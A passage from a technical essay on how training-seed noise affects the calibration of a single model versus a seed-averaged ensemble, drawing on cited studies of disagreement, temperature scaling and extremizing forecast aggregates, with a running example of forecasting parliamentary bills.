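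Repeat runs are much more common for fine-tuning, which costs less. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, but pairs of seeds gave different answers to 5% of the questions. Disagreement ranged from 2% on the sentiment of film reviews to 32% on a small test of cause and effect. Some of the figures can't be right, because two models that average 90% accuracy must both be correct on at least 80% of questions, and the paper reports 52% for one such task. The contrast between tasks is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

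*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a larger and more recent example, retrained a 7-billion-parameter system at four training-set sizes, with three new seeds at each size. Models that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. Larger training sets had seemed to help with the original seed, but the average over the new seeds was flat across the four sizes.

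Even when the average spread is small, the answers to some questions can vary a lot. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 40 copies of a language model to classify people from rows of a table. On census data with 128 training examples, the gap between the highest and lowest probability for a person averaged 10 percentage points, and the variance averaged 0.01. If everyone had a gap of 10 points, the variance could not exceed 0.0025, so most of the variation must come from a minority of people. This is consistent with the 10% of people who got conflicting classifications. A single model that applied the average spread to everyone would correct most answers too much and a few far too little.

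Fine-tuning experiments usually start every run from the same pretrained model, so they leave out the noise from pretraining, which can be most of the total. *GSLM2* (2026) describes a speech system with two stages, an encoder that turns sound into units and a language model trained on those units. Retraining the encoder accounted for 67% to 98% of the total variance, depending on the test. Someone who retrained only the language model would have underestimated the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.7 to 7.

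### Smaller models as proxies

Developers who can't afford to repeat the full training run might train ten small models and use their spread as the estimate. In the experiments of Fehlauer and colleagues, that estimate would probably be too high. Sibling models became less alike when they began to use context, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, and the smallest never did. Stopping a large model early to save money could mislead in the same way, because siblings can become less alike while all of them are improving.

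Model size may matter mainly because it affects accuracy. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 image classifiers for each combination of medical dataset and network design, changing only the starting weights of the last layer. Almost all the models within a combination were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, yet the share of cases on which they weren't unanimous ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for one on breast ultrasound. On breast ultrasound, a larger network raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and the share of unanimous cases by 12.8. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and unanimity hardly changed. A proxy should therefore match the full model's accuracy on the relevant questions as closely as possible, which a much smaller model usually can't.

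A smaller proxy model can also underestimate the seed noise, because some instability appears only at full size. The true accuracy of BERT-Large, the bigger of Jordan's two language models, varied ten times as much between seeds as BERT-Base's.

### Estimates from a single training run

A single training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the variation in scores between late checkpoints could serve as a proxy for seed noise. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between one run's last checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

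That is useful for benchmark scores, but a high R² doesn't mean the two kinds of noise are equal in size. Checkpoints are likely to understate the spread across seeds on individual questions. In the PolyPythias runs, each model's answers converged to their final values toward the end of training, but agreement with other seeds didn't increase. Late checkpoints also share their run's tilt, so the differences between them can't reveal it.

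Other methods disturb the finished model and watch how its answers change. Dropout switches off a random selection of weights on each pass, and weight perturbation shifts them slightly. Hamman and colleagues compared both with a measure of their own, local stability, which disturbs the input instead of the weights. They take k points x₁, …, x_k close to the model's internal representation of the input x and compute

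S = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

where f is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer. The score is high if the model stays confident throughout the neighbourhood. With 30 such points, local stability predicted which census cases varied most across 100 retrained models better than the alternatives did. The rank correlation with the true variance was 0.80, against 0.70 for dropout, 0.55 for a search over perturbed weights and 0.39 for the model's own confidence. On German credit data, however, confidence alone did about as well as local stability.

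A rank correlation measures only how well a method orders the cases. Doubling every estimate of the spread would leave the rank correlation unchanged but would change the lone model's correction. The size of the estimate also depends on how strongly one perturbs the model, and there is no natural setting for that. Hamman and colleagues found that very small perturbations added no information beyond the model's own confidence and large ones destroyed all information about the case. Dropout and small perturbations also explore models close to the one already trained, whereas training with another seed may produce a quite different model.

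These methods are best for deciding which questions should get a larger or smaller spread, once actual retraining has set the average spread. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, conclude that training several versions and comparing them is still the only approach that works for every kind of model and dataset. Their versions may also differ in training settings or data, so the spread between them can include more than seed noise.

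### Asking the same question many times

Asking a language model about the bill 100 times does not measure the seed noise, because the weights are the same every time. If the seed raised the model's log-odds on this bill by 0.5, it raised all 100 answers by 0.5, so comparing them with each other cannot reveal the shift. The answers differ because of sampling noise, the variation that comes from choosing words at random while generating a response. Averaging the 100 answers removes nearly all of the sampling noise but leaves the seed noise unchanged.

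Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in benchmark scores into a part from variation between repeated answers to the same question and a part from the choice of questions. When two models are compared, the first part is usually larger. Wang notes that the training seed is another source of noise, which can be measured only by training with different seeds. "Seed" can also mean the number that fixes the random choices in generating an answer, as it does in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), which points out that a single model's knowledge is fixed no matter how often it is asked.

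A model's answers can therefore agree with each other and still be wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites Ding's finding that, on a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even where more than 80% of its answers agreed. Those errors could come from the seed or from something all sibling models share, and asking one model the same question repeatedly can't separate the two.

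Sampling noise can also inflate a measured spread. Suppose seed noise is 0.5 and sampling noise is 1.2. If a developer asks each sibling once, the answers will have a spread of √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3. The developer should average many answers from each sibling before measuring the spread, or read the probability directly from the model's output if possible.

### What a different history would have changed

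Even a perfectly measured cross-seed spread leaves out the effect of chance in the training labels, which all siblings share. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, consider models that learn probabilities from yes-or-no outcomes. A past bill may have had a 60% chance of passing, but the training data record only that it passed. If a few close votes had gone the other way, the same recipe would have learned from different labels and might give today's bill a different credence.

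The regret of a case here means the variance of the model's probability for it across repeated rounds of redrawing the training labels from their true probabilities and retraining. Regret tends to be higher for cases whose true probability is near 50% and for cases with few similar training examples.

Regret can be large even when seed noise is zero. Some simple models, such as regularized linear classifiers, reach practically the same solution from any seed. Suppose such a model learns the base rate from 50 past bills, of which 15 passed. It will estimate 30% with every seed, but chance in those 50 votes alone gives the estimate a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. In the bill example's terms, this is part of the shared error.

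Estimating regret means treating the trained model's probabilities as true, drawing new sets of labels from them, retraining on each set, and measuring the variance of the resulting predictions. George and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased in general. For example, if a model gave only probabilities of 0 and 1, the new labels would be the same every time and its estimated regret would be zero. The method also requires many training runs, so with only one model it is no easier than measuring seed noise.

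Comparing models from different developers would capture only some of this variation. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that disagreement between models adds useful information to a single model's repeated answers, but warns that this disagreement understates the uncertainty when the models learned from similar data.

### Checking a claimed spread

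Before using someone else's figure for the spread, it is worth checking the following.

- Which stages of training did they repeat? *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) says plainly that some of its seed results start from one shared model and don't measure variation in the full pipeline. Many papers leave readers to work this out.
- How many complete runs were there? With three runs, the true standard deviation of the tilt could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With ten, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times. The deviations need fewer runs because every question adds data about them.
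- Did they borrow the figure from another recipe? *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) had only three seeds for most of its training sets, so it took the noise level from a related recipe with eight. It states the assumption that both are equally noisy, and a lone model that borrows a figure should test that assumption if it can.
- Is the figure about single questions or about an average score? A standard deviation of 0.15 points in accuracy can go with disagreement on one question in twenty.
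- Is it in log-odds? A spread of five percentage points is about 0.2 in log-odds at 50% but more than 0.5 at 90%.
- Did they average out sampling noise, and does "seed" mean a new training run?
- Does the figure still include a tilt that the lone model has already corrected?
- Were the questions like the ones the model will face? A spread measured on grammar tests or photographs may be a poor guide to parliamentary votes, especially votes held long after the training text ends.

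## Working out which is calibrated, the single model or the seed average

A single model can't work out whether to lower its 90% just from knowing the exact spread across seeds. Averaging across seeds lowers confidence, so a single model and its seed average can't both be calibrated unless the seeds all agree. If the seed average is calibrated, the single model is overconfident and should make its probabilities less extreme. If the single model is calibrated, it should leave its probabilities alone, and the seed average should be extremized. Both cases can occur with the same spread.

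### The same spread with different outcomes

Suppose each seed of a training recipe gives every one of 200 bills a probability of either 70% or 30%. For each of the 100 popular bills, three quarters of the seeds give 70% and the rest give 30%, so the seed average is 60%. For each of the 100 unpopular bills, the proportions are reversed, so the seed average is 40%. A single model from this recipe will typically give 75 of the popular bills and 25 of the unpopular ones a probability of 70%.

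Suppose 60% of the popular bills and 40% of the unpopular ones pass, so the seed average is calibrated. Of the 100 bills to which the single model gave 70%, 45 popular and 10 unpopular ones pass, so the model should lower its 70% to 55%.

Now suppose that 90% of the popular bills and 10% of the unpopular ones pass. Of the 100 bills that the lone model puts at 70%, about 70 pass, so the lone model is already calibrated. The seed average is badly underconfident, because it gives the popular bills 60% when 90% of them pass.

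The seeds give the same answers in both scenarios, and only the votes in parliament differ. A developer could therefore train a thousand seeds and measure their spread perfectly without learning which scenario is real.

### How much confidence averaging removes

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, use a score called the deviation from calibration, or DC:

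DC = Brier score − average of p(1 − p)

The second term is the Brier score that the model would get if its credences were calibrated. For events given a credence of 90%, it is 0.09. If only 77% of such events happen, the actual Brier score is 0.194 and the DC is +0.104. A positive DC indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. A calibrated model has a DC of zero, but a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others can also have a DC of zero.

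To see what averaging does, take one question with outcome y, and suppose the seeds' credences have mean m and variance s². A single model's squared error, averaged over seeds, is (y − m)² + s², which is s² more than the seed average's. Its p(1 − p), averaged over seeds, is m(1 − m) − s², which is s² less. The single model's DC is therefore higher by 2s². Averaging over all questions, and writing v for the mean variance across seeds, gives

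DC(seed average) = DC(single model) − 2v

where DC(single model) means the average over seeds. Rahaman and Thiery give a version for any finite set of models. With K siblings, the expected drop is 2v(1 − 1/K), so two siblings produce half of the full drop and ten produce 90% of it.

Suppose v is 0.01, a spread of ten percentage points. The seed average has a DC of −0.02 if the single model is calibrated, and the single model has a DC of +0.02 if the seed average is calibrated. The spread determines the difference between the two scores but not which of them, if either, is zero, and both may even have the same sign.

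DC treats confidence as distance from 50%, so a model that gives 30% to everything when 40% of the events happen has a DC of +0.04, although its only fault is a tilt. It is best to remove any tilt first and then ask how far credences should move relative to the base rate.

### How far each would have to move

A straight-line correction has the form

corrected credence = base rate + slope × (credence − base rate)

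Once the tilt is removed, the slope that minimizes the Brier score is the covariance between credences and outcomes divided by the variance of the credences across questions. A slope below 1 shrinks credences, and a slope above 1 extremizes them.

Seed noise affects only the variance. The program picks the seed without any information about how a bill will fare, so across seeds the noise has no covariance with the outcome. The single model and the seed average therefore have the same covariance with outcomes. But a single model's credences vary more from question to question, because their variance is the variance of the seed averages plus v. It follows that

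slope for the single model = R × slope for the seed average

R = variance of the seed averages / (variance of the seed averages + v)

The reliability ratio, R, is the share of the variance in a single model's credences across questions that does not come from seed noise. If the seed average is calibrated, its slope is 1 and the single model's slope is R. If the single model is calibrated, its slope is 1 and the seed average's slope is 1/R.

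For example, suppose a single model's credences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, a variance of 0.04. If v is 0.01, R is 0.75. With a base rate of 30% and a calibrated seed average, a single model's 90% should fall to 75%. If the single model is calibrated instead, its 90% should not change, and a seed average of 75% should rise to 90%. In the example of the 200 bills, R is only 0.25, which is why 70% fell to 55% in the first scenario. A straight line is only an approximation and can go wrong near the ends of the range. Here, stretching a 90% seed average's distance from the base rate by 1/0.75 would give 110%.

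The derivation also requires that nobody chose the seed by looking at the outcomes. If developers train ten models and keep the one that scored best on last year's bills, that model's noise on those bills will tend to match the results, so they would need fresh questions to estimate the slope.

A single model can also be underconfident, with a slope above 1, and should then extremize. Seed noise can't cause this underconfidence, because it can only lower a single model's slope, but a training method that discourages confident answers might. The table shows this case and the others for a base rate of 30%, a variance of 0.04 in the single model's credences, and v = 0.01.

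| Situation | Slope for the single model | A lone 70% becomes | Slope for the seed average | DC of single model | DC of seed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both overconfident | 0.60 | 54% | 0.80 | +0.032 | +0.012 |
| Seed average calibrated | 0.75 | 60% | 1.00 | +0.020 | 0 |
| Single model overconfident, seed average too timid | 0.90 | 66% | 1.20 | +0.008 | −0.012 |
| Single model calibrated | 1.00 | 70% | 1.33 | 0 | −0.020 |
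| Both too timid | 1.20 | 78% | 1.60 | −0.016 | −0.036 |

Shrinking the single model's probabilities by R = 0.75 improves its Brier score by 0.0025 if the seed average is calibrated and worsens it by the same amount if the single model is. Shrinking that far helps only if the true slope is below 0.875, halfway between R and 1. So some evidence about which of the two is calibrated is needed before shrinking the single model's probabilities.

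### Disagreement that matches the error rate

An early result seemed to favour the seed average. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on the same images with different seeds, then compared their top answers on test images. The two networks disagreed with each other about as often as each was wrong. There was no obvious reason to expect this, since disagreement could have ranged from zero, if the networks made identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the match in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets, but one might have expected networks trained on the same images to agree much more.

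Jiang and colleagues proved that if the seeds' votes are calibrated, a network is wrong as often as it disagrees with a network trained from another seed, because the right answer then behaves like the vote of one more seed. Jordan's formula for predicting the variance between runs from their error rate also assumes that the votes are calibrated.

The result is also a special case of the DC identity. A vote is a credence of 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is zero and the DC of a single network's votes is just its error rate. The term 2v is the disagreement rate. Therefore

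DC(vote share) = error rate − disagreement rate

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) reaches the same equality by splitting a network's error into bias and variance.

When only the seed differed, the match was not exact, and the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. With 10,000 training images, networks with different starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of test images and disagreed on 30.7%, so by the formula above their vote shares were slightly overconfident. The likely cause is that networks trained on the same images share some errors, since networks trained on different images disagreed slightly more often than they were wrong (35.4% against 34.1%).

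This is weak evidence about forecasts, because counting votes discards the credences. Suppose every sibling gives each bill in a group an 80% to 95% chance of passing, and 90% of the bills pass. The siblings all vote "yes" on every bill, so they never disagree, but they are wrong 10% of the time. Their vote share of 100% is overconfident, even though their credences may be perfectly calibrated. Most photographs have an answer that a good enough classifier could find, but many future events are uncertain even given all the available evidence.

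Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raised two further objections. The first is that the method is circular. Disagreement can stand in for the error rate only if the votes are calibrated, and checking that requires the right answers, which would give the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted this and added a caveat to the final version of their paper. The second is that the theorem also holds for a single model whose answers are drawn at random from its probabilities. If a calibrated model gives a 90% chance of "yes", two draws disagree 18% of the time, and one draw is wrong 18% of the time. The disagreement in the theorem therefore includes uncertainty about the event itself as well as variation between training runs.

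Kirsch and Gal also tested the calibration assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement between the networks, even among ordinary test images, and was worse still on images from a different source. Disagreement may still be useful for ranking models. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that the votes were badly calibrated on two sets of unusual images, yet the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.93 on one set and 0.98 on the other. But deciding whether to shrink a model's probabilities requires knowing whether the error rate is above or below the disagreement rate, which a ranking doesn't show.

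### What happened when researchers averaged probabilities

Experiments that average the credences themselves are closer to the problem. They mostly use temperature scaling, which for a yes-or-no question means dividing the log-odds by a temperature T. A T above 1 moves credences toward 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away. Researchers choose T by comparing the model's answers with known outcomes. They often report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

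Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The single networks were overconfident, with a calibration error of 9.8 percentage points, and averaging them cut the error to 5.9. Recalibrating each network separately reduced the single networks' error to 2.1 points, but averaging the recalibrated networks raised it to 13.2. Averaging helped the original networks only because it offset their overconfidence.

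They averaged the predictions first and then fitted a temperature to the average, a method they called pool-then-calibrate. This reduced the error to 3.4 points. The fitted temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so the averages needed sharpening. The original CIFAR-100 networks therefore seem to belong in the middle row of the table, where the single model is overconfident and the seed average is underconfident. A single network trained with that recipe should shrink its probabilities, but by less than R implies.

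Some of their other networks were underconfident even before averaging. They had trained these with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, so that the network learns from pictures that are, say, 70% cat and 30% dog. Mixup tends to make networks underconfident, and averaging such networks increases the underconfidence. In one experiment with 1,000 training images, the calibration error rose from 7.3 points for a single network to 12.4 for an average of four and 13.9 for an average of fifteen. The forecasts still improved overall, with the Brier score falling from 0.464 to 0.440 and then 0.432. Fitting a temperature after averaging corrected the underconfidence.

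Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at accuracy. The average's confidence in its top answer can't exceed the mean confidence that the individual networks have in their own top answers. If confidence matches accuracy overall for the average and for each network, then the average can't be more accurate than the networks are on average. But averaging usually does improve accuracy (from 70.8% to 78.4% in the CIFAR-100 experiment above), and when it does, the average of calibrated networks must be underconfident. Wu and Gales found that the best temperature was lower for the average than for its members with every network design they compared on CIFAR-100. They also proved that averaging can't create a tilt, because if each model's mean credence matches the base rate, the seed average's does too.

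Whether the single model or the average ends up calibrated depends partly on which one the developers tuned. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared tuning each model alone with tuning the average, on images, molecules, tables and news articles. When they used the average's performance to decide how long to train, the models trained for longer. The average improved, but the individual models generally became worse calibrated. On CIFAR-10, recalibrating each network separately improved the single networks but worsened the average. Tuning the temperature for the average was better overall, though the gains were often small, and on the molecules it could make calibration worse.

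A model trained as part of a group but used alone may therefore be overconfident by design, and R is a sensible first guess for its correction. If developers tuned the model to perform well alone, they have probably moved it closer to the case in the "single model calibrated" row.

### Evidence from language models

Pretrained language models are close to calibrated when they predict the next word. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*) tested 45 released models with between 7 million and 72 billion parameters. They used half of a collection of recent texts to fit a correction to each model's confidence in its top prediction, then scored the correction on the other half. It never improved the log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next) by more than 0.044%. More flexible corrections,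 which could change the whole set of probabilities, gained less than 0.34%.

These results put next-word prediction near the "single model calibrated" row. By the DC identity, averaging such models' probabilities should give underconfident predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested averages of small character-level language models and found them nearly calibrated too, but they averaged log-probabilities. The DC identity doesn't apply to that kind of average, which preserves more confidence. For example, two siblings at 77% and 96% average about 86% in probability but 90% in log-odds.

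A model that is calibrated when predicting next words may not be calibrated when predicting parliamentary votes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a small gain from recalibration doesn't prove that little miscalibration remains, since a better correction might find more. Most models in use have also had further training, which can undo their calibration. In *Shrome at Touché* (2026), a study of causal claims in text, four copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds each needed a temperature between 2.18 and 2.39 to correct their overconfidence. A temperature of 2.3 would lower a yes-or-no answer of 90% to 72%. The four temperatures were so close that a fifth copy trained on its own could reasonably have used one of them. Seed noise may not explain all of this overconfidence, because fine-tuning usually repeats a small set of examples many times, which can make a model overconfident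 with any seed.

The right direction of adjustment can also change with the questions. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) averaged several language models after calibrating each one. On text like the training data, the average was underconfident and needed a temperature below 1, but on text from an outside source, the same kind of average was overconfident and needed one above 1. These models differed in design as well as seed, but the lesson applies to forecasting too. A model calibrated on questions like those in its training data may be overconfident about next year's politics, even if the spread between training runs hasn't changed.

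### Correcting twice

The most likely mistake is to shrink a model that someone has already recalibrated. Suppose a recipe's seed average is calibrated and R is 0.75. The developers of a single model compare its answers with several hundred outcomes, find that the best slope is 0.75, and build that correction in. The model now gives 75% to a bill it would have given 90%, which matches the actual frequency.

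The model then reads a report on its recipe showing that siblings disagree and that R is 0.75. If it shrinks its probabilities again, its 75% falls to 64%. This second correction worsens the Brier score by about 0.0014, more than half the improvement from the first.

The model could not detect this mistake from the spread. Recalibration multiplies every credence's distance from the base rate by 0.75, which shrinks the seed noise and the real differences between questions in the same proportion, so measuring R again on recalibrated siblings would still give 0.75. A lone model can avoid the mistake only if it knows how its developers produced the number or can compare it with outcomes.

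Ordinary training can have the same effect as deliberate recalibration, if it has already taught the model to allow for seed noise.

Pool-then-calibrate suggests that a single model, though it has nothing to pool, should also make any adjustment for seed noise before its probabilities are compared with outcomes. The comparison can then show whether the adjustment went too far, which it can't do for an adjustment made afterwards.

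Recalibration can determine whether the single model or the seed average is calibrated, but only for the mix of questions that the developers used. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of language models that give probabilities for decisions in several fields. The smallest model was overconfident by 3.0 percentage points on general questions and calibrated on average on medical ones. Its developers fitted one temperature, 1.108, to all the fields together. Overconfidence on general questions fell to 1.4 points, but the medical answers became underconfident by 1.1 points and the financial ones by 2.0.

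### When the spread differs between questions

A recalibrated model can still use the spread if it knows how the spread varies from question to question, because a single correction for all questions averages over those differences. Fehlauer and colleagues found that siblings agree much more about common words than rare ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement shrinks more slowly with model size on words that are hard to predict, and that siblings disagree more on specialized material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

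Suppose half of the bills are well covered in the news and half are obscure. Before recalibration, v is 0.002 for the well-covered bills and 0.018 for the obscure ones, so the average is still 0.01. The seed average is calibrated for both kinds, and its variance across bills is 0.03 within each kind. R is about 0.94 for the well-covered bills and 0.625 for the obscure ones, but the developers' single correction used 0.75 for all bills.

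| | Well-covered bills | Obscure bills |
|---|---|---|
| Original credence | 90% | 90% |
| After the single correction | 75% | 75% |
| Right correction for this kind of bill | 86% | 68% |
| Further slope needed after recalibration | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The model should therefore move some of its recalibrated credences outward and others inward. For each kind of question, the further slope is the R for that kind divided by the overall R. These adjustments offset each other across the whole set of questions, so this isn't correcting twice. In this example, they improve the Brier score by a further 0.0009.

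The adjustment doesn't require knowing whether the seed average was calibrated to begin with. If the seed average was overconfident or underconfident to the same degree on both kinds of bill, the recalibration has already corrected for that, and the ratio of the two Rs is still correct.

The degree might not be the same, however, because Kirsch and Gal found that calibration worsens where networks disagree. Obscure bills may have more shared error as well as more seed noise, in which case 68% would still be too high. Or the model may have learned to give less extreme probabilities for obscure bills, so that its 75% was already right for both kinds. The developers can find out by checking how often each kind of bill passes when the model gives it 75%.

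## Why forecast aggregators extremize, and whether their reasons reach a single model

Forecasting researchers apply the same straight-line correction to crowds, using the average forecast in place of a single model's credence, as Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024) do in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*. Researchers who fit the slope to past crowd forecasts usually get a value above 1. If the reasons for this also hold for a single model, the 90% for the bill should go up. Baron and colleagues give two reasons: noise near the ends of the probability scale pulls the average toward the middle, and forecasters keep their probabilities closer to 50% because they know they lack information that others have.

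### Noise near the ends of the scale

Suppose the evidence about a bill supports a forecast of 90%, and random error raises or lowers each forecaster's log-odds by 1. Half of the forecasters then say 96% and the other half say 77%. The errors are equal in log-odds, but a given change in log-odds moves a probability less as it nears 100%, so the high forecasts are 6 points too high and the low ones are 13 points too low. The average is therefore 86%. Multiplying its log-odds by about 1.2 brings it back to 90%. The formula pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ) makes this adjustment when a is 1.2.

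Averaging probabilities causes the distortion, so other ways of summarizing the same forecasts avoid it. Averaging the log-odds gives 90%. The median of a large crowd also gives 90%, as long as errors are as likely to be high as low.

A lone model has only one of these numbers and no average to correct. It knows its own answer but not the right one, so it has to consider which way its seed is likely to have pushed it, as in the case for shrinking. Models from different seeds would give this bill 86% on average when the evidence supports 90%, but that doesn't justify raising a lone model's answer, because the average is for a bill whose right answer is already fixed at 90%. Among the bills the model puts at 90%, some should have been at 77% and were pushed up, and others should have been at 96% and were pushed down. Even if the two kinds are equally common, only 86% of these bills will pass.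 The 96% bills would have to be more than twice as common as the 77% bills before the model should raise its answer. The same noise can therefore make the average of many forecasts too close to 50% and each single forecast too extreme.

The distortion does affect a single model that averages its own repeated answers. Suppose its answers to one question centre on 90%, with sampling noise that has a standard deviation of 1.2 in log-odds. The average of the probabilities will be about 85%. The model can avoid this by averaging log-odds or taking the median, though neither method removes any seed noise.

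### Holding back for missing information

Extremizing also improved the median forecast, which should have needed no correction if noise were the only reason to extremize, as Baron and colleagues first thought. The best value of a was 1.78 for self-described experts and 2.34 for everyone else. Extremizing cut the Brier score of the experts' median from 0.176 to 0.160, and that of the others' median from 0.184 to 0.153.

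Their explanation is that each forecaster allows for what she doesn't know. Her evidence might point strongly to "yes", but she knows the rest of the evidence could bring the probability below 50%, so she gives a more moderate answer. In their model, she multiplies the log-odds that her evidence suggests by some c below 1. If everyone does this, the median is too moderate by the same factor, and setting a = 1/c corrects it. The fitted values imply a c of 0.56 for the experts and 0.43 for the others. Experts presumably hold back less because they think they have more of the relevant information.

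The gap between the best factors for the mean and the median also gives an estimate of the noise. Before any holding back, the noise had a standard deviation of 2.47 in log-odds for the experts and 2.98 for the others, compared with only 0.5 or 1.0 for seed noise in the bill example. At 0.5, averaging the probabilities of many siblings centred on 90% would give 89%, so the distortion near the ends of the scale would be small even for siblings.

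To see why pooled information matters more, suppose five forecasters each give a bill a 60% chance of passing. They agree exactly, so noise hasn't distorted their average. The probability that their pooled evidence supports depends on how they arrived at 60%.

| How the five forecasters reached 60% | What their pooled evidence supports |
|---|---|
| All read the same report | 60% |
| Each started from 50% and found separate evidence | 88% |
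| Each started from a base rate of 30% and found separate evidence | 99.6% |

Separate evidence here means evidence that is independent once one knows whether the bill passes. In the second row, each forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 1.5, and doing that five times gives odds of 7.6 to 1. In the third row, each forecaster's evidence had to multiply the odds by 3.5 to get from 30% to 60%. The formula gives the same result in all three cases, which is 73% when a = 2.5.

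If only one of the five had made a forecast, the pooled evidence would be just that person's, which supports 60% in every row, so the formula would have nothing to recover.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Averaging calibrated forecasts has the same effect as holding back, whoever makes the forecasts. Satopää and Ungar prove that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate if at least two of the forecasts given weight sometimes differ. Ranjan and Gneiting proved this for probabilities in 2010, and the newer theorem covers forecasts of any quantity.

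*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example of how this happens. A basket holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Two forecasters each see a flip of a coin drawn at random from the basket, then give the probability that it is the two-headed one. A forecaster who sees heads should say 67% and one who sees tails should say 0%, and both are calibrated.

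If the two forecasters saw different flips and both came up heads, their average probability that the coin is two-headed is 67%, but the two flips together support 80%. If one saw heads and the other tails, their average is 33%, but the correct probability is 0% because the tails proves that the coin is fair. Both averages are too close to the starting probability of 50%. If the forecasters saw the same flip, they would always agree and their average would need no correction.

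The proof works by comparing squared errors. Let Y be the outcome and X a calibrated forecast. Whenever X takes some value, Y averages that same value, so the average of XY equals the average of X². Expanding (Y − X)² then gives

average squared error of X = average of Y² − average of X²

Now let A be the simple average of two calibrated forecasts, X₁ and X₂. The same steps give

average squared error of A = average of Y² − average of A² − ½ × average of (X₁ − X₂)²

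If A were calibrated, its error would follow the first equation, which has no third term. That term is positive if the two forecasts ever differ, so A can't be calibrated. A is underconfident, meaning that its error is smaller than a calibrated forecaster's would be with the same moderate probabilities. In the coin example with different flips, the average has a Brier score of 0.139, while a calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities just as often would score 0.194.

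For two siblings, the third term equals v, the average variance of their credences across seeds. The theorem therefore generalizes the case where the single model is calibrated and the seed average needs a slope of 1/R. It assumes that each forecast is calibrated, so it can't show that a single model is. But if the model is calibrated, its credence should not change. When the forecaster sees one flip come up heads and gives a 67% chance that the coin is two-headed, it is two-headed in 67% of such cases, even if the average of her forecast and a colleague's would be underconfident.

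### Different information and different mistakes

Satopää and Ungar acknowledge that extremizing may seem strange to statisticians, who have known since a 1961 paper by James and Stein that shrinking can improve estimates. James and Stein showed that when someone measures three or more quantities with random error of a known size, pulling the measurements toward a fixed point by the right amount lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are.

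The two results don't conflict, because they make different assumptions about why the numbers vary. A noisy measurement is the true value plus an error, so measurements are more spread out than the true values and should move inward. Calibrated forecasts vary only because the forecaster knows something about each question, and the more she knows, the more they vary. Satopää and Ungar show that a forecast using all the information in a set of calibrated forecasts would vary at least as much as the most variable one. The average of the set can't vary more than the most variable one and usually varies less, so it should move outward.

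The main difficulty in applying advice about crowds to training seeds is that some of the variation in a single model's credences across questions is seed noise, whereas for calibrated forecasters that variation reflects knowledge. Extremizing the model's credences therefore amplifies the noise too.

Satopää and colleagues reject the measurement-error view of human forecasters, because it would require people to all be "trying to apply the same procedures to the same data" while making many small mistakes. That is a poor description of 2,000 volunteers reading different newspapers, but it fits sibling models almost literally. If siblings also learn somewhat different things from the same data, their average might need more extremizing, but a single model would still have only what it learned itself.

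Even for crowds, the benefit of extremizing depends heavily on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää and Ungar simulated five forecasters of a numerical quantity. When the forecasters had entirely separate information, the best extremizing factor for their average was 5.01, and extremizing cut the squared error from 0.70 to 0.20. When they shared most of their information, the best factor was 1.30 and the error fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. The pattern was weaker when Satopää and Ungar combined simple statistical models that predicted the strength of concrete. The best factor was 1.70 for two models with no inputs in common and 1.44 for two that shared some inputs.

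### Away from the base rate

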